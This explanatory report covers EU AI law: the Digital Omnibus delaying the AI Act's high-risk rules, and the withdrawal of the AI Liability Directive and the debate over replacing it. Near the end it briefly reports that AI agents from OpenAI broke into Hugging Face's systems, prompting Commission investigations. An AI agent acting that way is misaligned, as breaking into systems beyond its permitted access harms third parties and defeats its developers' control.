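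The high-risk duties apply to systems on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the 16-month delay extends it to Annex III systems that enter the market during that time.

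Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in April 2026 but disagreed over the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives 16 June as the date of Parliament's position and 29 June as the date of the Council's decision. The regulation is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started for Annex III. Companies had been unsure for eight months whether the rules would start in August.

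### The other changes

Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers may not sell a system made for these purposes, or a general image generator whose ability to produce such material is foreseeable and reproducible, unless they have taken reasonable measures to prevent it in the latter case. Users violate the ban only if they intend to make such material.

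Small midcaps can now use the simplified technical documentation that the Act already allowed for SMEs. SMEs without partner or linked companies can now follow the simplified quality management rules that the Act had reserved for the smallest firms. For most breaches, but not for banned practices, a small midcap's maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

The AI Office gains the most power. It already supervised general-purpose models. It will now also supervise AI systems if the same company or group makes both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities will still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and several sensitive areas, including the courts. The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up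 to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that its original version of this change would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them from elsewhere in the Commission, and that national authorities would together need 117 to do the same work.

The Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive data to test AI systems for bias. A developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, for instance, to find out whether a tool treats some groups worse. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases, and the Omnibus extends this to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems. They must show that other data would not work, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission wanted to relax part of the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the adopted law keeps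 the stricter wording.

On the same day, the Commission proposed a companion omnibus to amend data and privacy law. It had not become law by early December 2026, and Parliament and the Council still had to agree on it.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have one main law to follow, and the level of protection will depend on how closely those requirements match the AI Act's.

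### What already applies

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that the Omnibus was not a general pause. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, even though business leaders had asked to delay them. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

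Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes started on 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do this, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It appears to have announced no fine or finding of a breach in the first four months. Four months is too short to conclude much, since an investigation can easily take longer and its early steps may not be public.

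### Too little change, or too much

The Omnibus may look like little more than extra time to companies that wanted simpler rules. The July letter had asked for a delay so that the EU could simplify the Act further, yet most of the high-risk requirements are unchanged. The new dates are also fixed, so companies could again face duties before standards are ready in December 2027. The Commission says that it will publish guidelines well before then to fill the gaps, and that standards are voluntary anyway. Companies have reason to doubt that the guidelines will come in time, given how late the classification guidelines were.

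Still, the standards work lacked time most of all, and some of the savings go beyond time. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but did not show how much of that would count towards its target of cutting reporting duties by 25%.

Digital-rights groups, by contrast, worry that simplification weakens protection. The Commission replies that the Omnibus changes neither which systems the Act covers nor what they must do. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, similarly argues that the proposed delay leaves the core safeguards unchanged. Until the new dates, though, people go without protections such as the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The Commission told Member States that this right has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. A job applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool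 in early 2027 therefore cannot use that right. The exemption for older systems also lets some tools avoid the technical requirements for longer.

Parliament and the Council kept some safeguards that the Commission had wanted to remove. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments to encourage it. The adopted law keeps a weaker duty on companies. The Commission had also wanted to end a public register of systems that providers have judged exempt from the high-risk rules, but the law keeps it.

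The complaint that the Commission rushed the Omnibus is harder to answer. The Commission published no impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no policy options that it "could meaningfully" test, and pointed to its consultations and a staff paper on costs and savings. The August 2026 deadline was a good reason to move fast, since the high-risk rules might otherwise have started before anyone could change them. But there clearly were options to compare, since the Commission chose a flexible start while Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

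## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive was a 2022 proposal to help people who sue over harm from AI. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. Virkkunen publicly defended the decision, although von der Leyen had not mentioned liability in her mission letter and Michael McGrath, the Commissioner for Democracy, Justice and the Rule of Law, was responsible for the proposal.

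### McGrath's file

Before the 2024 hearings, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee sent its question about the proposal to McGrath. In his written answers that October, McGrath acknowledged gaps in the law on "liability for AI-caused harm". He promised to look closely into why Parliament and the Council disagreed, but did not promise to get the directive passed.

He probably had no instruction from von der Leyen on the subject. In the same answers, he cites his mission letter for his tasks on data protection and on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, but not for liability. This is only indirect evidence, since he did not have to cite the letter every time.

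Virkkunen seems to have become the public defender of the withdrawal because she was the Commissioner for AI. She discussed it with the Financial Times in the week the Commission announced it. In April 2025 she presented the AI Continent Action Plan to the Legal Affairs Committee, and members spent much of the session asking about liability, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

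### Disclosure and a presumption

The Commission published the proposal on 28 September 2022. It concerned non-contractual claims, in which people sue over harm without relying on a contract. It would have left national definitions of fault and damage alone and changed only how claimants could prove their case. Cristina Frattone explains the proposal's two tools in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

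Under one provision of the proposed directive, a court could order a company to hand over technical documents about a high-risk AI system, even before the claimant had filed a lawsuit. The claimant first had to show that the claim was plausible. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and had to take trade secrets into account. If the company withheld or destroyed the documents, the court would presume that it had breached its duty, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*.

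The other tool was a presumption about causation. Normally, a claimant has to show how the defendant's fault led to the harm, which with AI can mean explaining why a system produced a particular output. Under the proposal, the claimant would prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as one in the AI Act. The court would then presume that the breach had led to the output, and the defendant could try to prove otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the link between the breach and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

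### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer rejects an applicant because a CV-screening tool from a software company gave her a low score. The tool marks people down for long career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage.

Under ordinary national fault rules, she has to show that someone breached a duty of care they owed her and that the breach caused her loss. Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI liability* points out that when several companies are involved, it can be hard to establish even who owed the duty. The best evidence is probably in the software company's test records, which she has never seen and the company may call a trade secret. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula on those grounds.

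She has a better chance against the retailer, because EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But she still has to find those facts, and the rule gives her little help against the software company.

Under the 2022 proposal, she could have asked a court for the test records, because hiring tools are high-risk. If they showed that the software company had skipped the AI Act's bias checks, the court would have presumed that this failure led to her low score. The company could have rebutted the presumption by showing, for instance, that she lacked a required qualification and would have scored just as low with the checks in place. She would still have had to prove that the score was the reason she didn't get the job.

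The proposal also had a large loophole. It did not cover damage from a human assessment if the AI system had only provided information or a recommendation. If a recruiter had looked at her score before rejecting her, the retailer could have argued that a person made the decision. Frattone thinks courts could have closed the loophole by attributing a decision to the AI system if the system's output had largely shaped it.

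Even if Parliament and the Council had passed the directive on Voss's timetable, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, she would have had to prove a breach of some other duty.

### What product liability covers

The EU did adopt another law that covers harm from AI, the Product Liability Directive. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and now covers software. It has its own rules on access to evidence and its own rebuttable presumptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a defective warehouse robot injured the applicant, she would have a fairly strong claim.

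The directive gives her little help with a lost job. It covers property damage, data loss and personal injury, including psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. Civil society groups pointed out in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) that it also does not cover discrimination, and that she could not sue the retailer as the user of the tool.

| What the applicant has to establish | National fault rules | 2022 proposal | Product Liability Directive |
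|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | She proves it | She proves it, with documents a court can order | Not needed, but the tool must be defective |
| Causation | She proves it | Court may presume that the fault led to the score | Court may presume that the defect led to the damage |
| Compensation for the lost job | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | None |

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the new Product Liability Directive, according to Inside Privacy. Many are likely to be late. In the second half of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve more states, including Germany, Italy and Poland, had draft laws. Others may have finished since. The new rules apply only to products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, so older software stays under the old rules.

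### Eight months from announcement to withdrawal

Parliament suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until it had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated version that matched the wording of the Act. A study for Parliament, published that September, recommended widening the proposal to all software and turning it into a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State.

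On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP steering the proposal through Parliament as rapporteur, set out a timetable, with his draft report due on 4 June and a parliamentary vote in February 2026. On 3 February he opened a six-week consultation. He asked companies whether existing law already covered the legal problems of AI and whether the directive should become a regulation, according to Kroet's *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules*.

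Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The Commission had six months to decide whether to scrap the proposal, and an official said it would wait for the views of Parliament and the Council, according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*.

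Parliament was divided. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while Andreas Schwab, from the same party, supported it and wanted to see how the AI Act worked first, according to Euronews' *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap AI liability rules* (2025). In May the internal market committee, which had an advisory role, called on the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting the directive. The Commission published the formal withdrawal in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

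### Why the Commission gave up

There is good evidence that national governments disliked the proposal. Freeman, a lawyer at Covington, reports strong opposition from a coalition of countries in the Council. In Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*, an EU official said governments had asked several times what the directive would add.

Negotiations on the directive had not started when the Commission predicted that they would fail. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Parliament had no position on the text because Voss had yet to publish his draft report. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing.

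Opponents in Parliament mostly argued that other laws already covered the problem. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who handled the proposal for the internal market committee, called it "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion in January 2025, before the Commission announced the withdrawal. The committee said people could already claim damages under national law, and it wanted evidence from the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive before any new legislation, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*.

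But overlap can't explain why the Commission changed its mind. When McGrath told Parliament in October 2024 that gaps remained, he already knew the outcome of the negotiations on the Product Liability Directive, and the AI Act was in force.

The competitiveness agenda is the better-supported explanation, because Virkkunen gave it herself. Three days after the announcement, she told the Financial Times that the Commission was dropping the proposal because it wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape, according to TechCrunch's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. The following week, however, an official from McGrath's department told the internal market committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

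Voss blamed industry lobbyists, telling IAPP that the Commission had "caved". CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, welcomed the withdrawal, but that doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

The argument that American pressure caused the withdrawal depends mostly on timing. The Commission adopted its work programme on 11 February, the same day that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Virkkunen denied that the Commission had acted under pressure from Washington. The speech can hardly have been the cause, since the Commission would have been preparing an annual programme for weeks. Washington may have applied pressure earlier and in private, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

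Most likely, the governments' reluctance made the proposal easy to drop, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to drop it when it did.

### The argument for uniform rules

On 9 April 2025 Virkkunen told the Legal Affairs Committee that the directive would not have given the EU one set of rules, because "member states implement the rules in different ways". She said she preferred regulations, according to Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*.

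She was right that directives leave differences between national laws. In January 2026 Hogan Lovells looked at France, Germany, Italy and Spain and described the national laws to implement the Product Liability Directive as still fragmented. The AI Liability Directive would probably have led to even larger differences, because it set only minimum rules and did not change how each country defines fault.

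But Virkkunen's reasoning supports a regulation, and the Commission did not propose one. Without a directive or a regulation, companies and claimants still face 27 national systems. Voss told Virkkunen at the same meeting that the EU needed liability rules "to create a true digital single market". The Commission has since applied her reasoning to company law. McGrath chose a regulation for "EU Inc.", a planned EU-wide type of company, because a directive would have brought back the fragmentation he wanted to end, according to IAPP's *European Commissioner McGrath discusses digital simplification, upcoming Digital Fairness Act proposal*.

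Governments that resisted a modest directive would probably have fought a regulation on liability harder, so Virkkunen's preferred instrument had little chance in the Council. Frattone warns that harmonising liability itself, as well as the rules of proof, would interfere significantly with national law. Virkkunen's argument to the committee, however, was about uniformity rather than political feasibility.

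She also told the committee that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. Seven months later the Commission proposed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, so her approach now means waiting much longer for evidence of how the Act works.

### Red tape or a route to compensation

Industry argued that companies already had too many laws to follow. Tech lobbyists said that the Product Liability Directive covered the issues, and the German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn agreed that product liability and national law gave consumers enough ways to claim. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that victims of AI discrimination can still sue under national law and that outcomes usually don't differ much between countries.

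The civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and McGrath two days before the April hearing, citing the example of a person who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty risk assessment and cannot realistically prove what went wrong. They wanted a new law to include liability without fault, which would have gone further than the 2022 proposal. They also argued that liability rules are not red tape, because companies don't have to do anything to comply before selling a product and face a claim only if someone is harmed. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, made a similar argument.

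The critics of the withdrawal have the better case on red tape. The directive would not have added to the regular reporting duties that von der Leyen wanted to cut, although easier lawsuits would have raised companies' legal and insurance costs. But the groups overstated the benefit to business when they said that EU rules would replace 27 regimes with one, which the 2022 proposal would not have done. Frattone notes that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, and therefore concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

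### Calls for a new law

Within days of the April hearing, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP, asked von der Leyen, McGrath and Virkkunen to include an updated version of the proposal in the digital simplification package due at the end of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*. The Commission did not include liability in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

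The debate resumed in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive has other limits in such a case. It does not cover damage to property used for business, and it is hard to apply to a model that a company is still testing and has not put on the market.

At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving these agents. But as Benifei points out, a fine under the Act punishes the company without compensating the victim.

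Much of Parliament's debate on the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026 was about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

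Jozef Síkela, the Commissioner for International Partnerships, spoke for the Commission. He said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He did not mention competitiveness, the reason Virkkunen had given the Financial Times.

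The Commission appears not to have made a new proposal on AI liability by early December 2026. Parliament can't propose a law, but a majority can formally request one, and McGrath promised in 2024 to respond to such requests. The Socialists and Greens would need votes from other groups. Voss might support them, since he called in the October debate for liability requirements as part of an international inspection system for AI, but much of his party opposes new rules.
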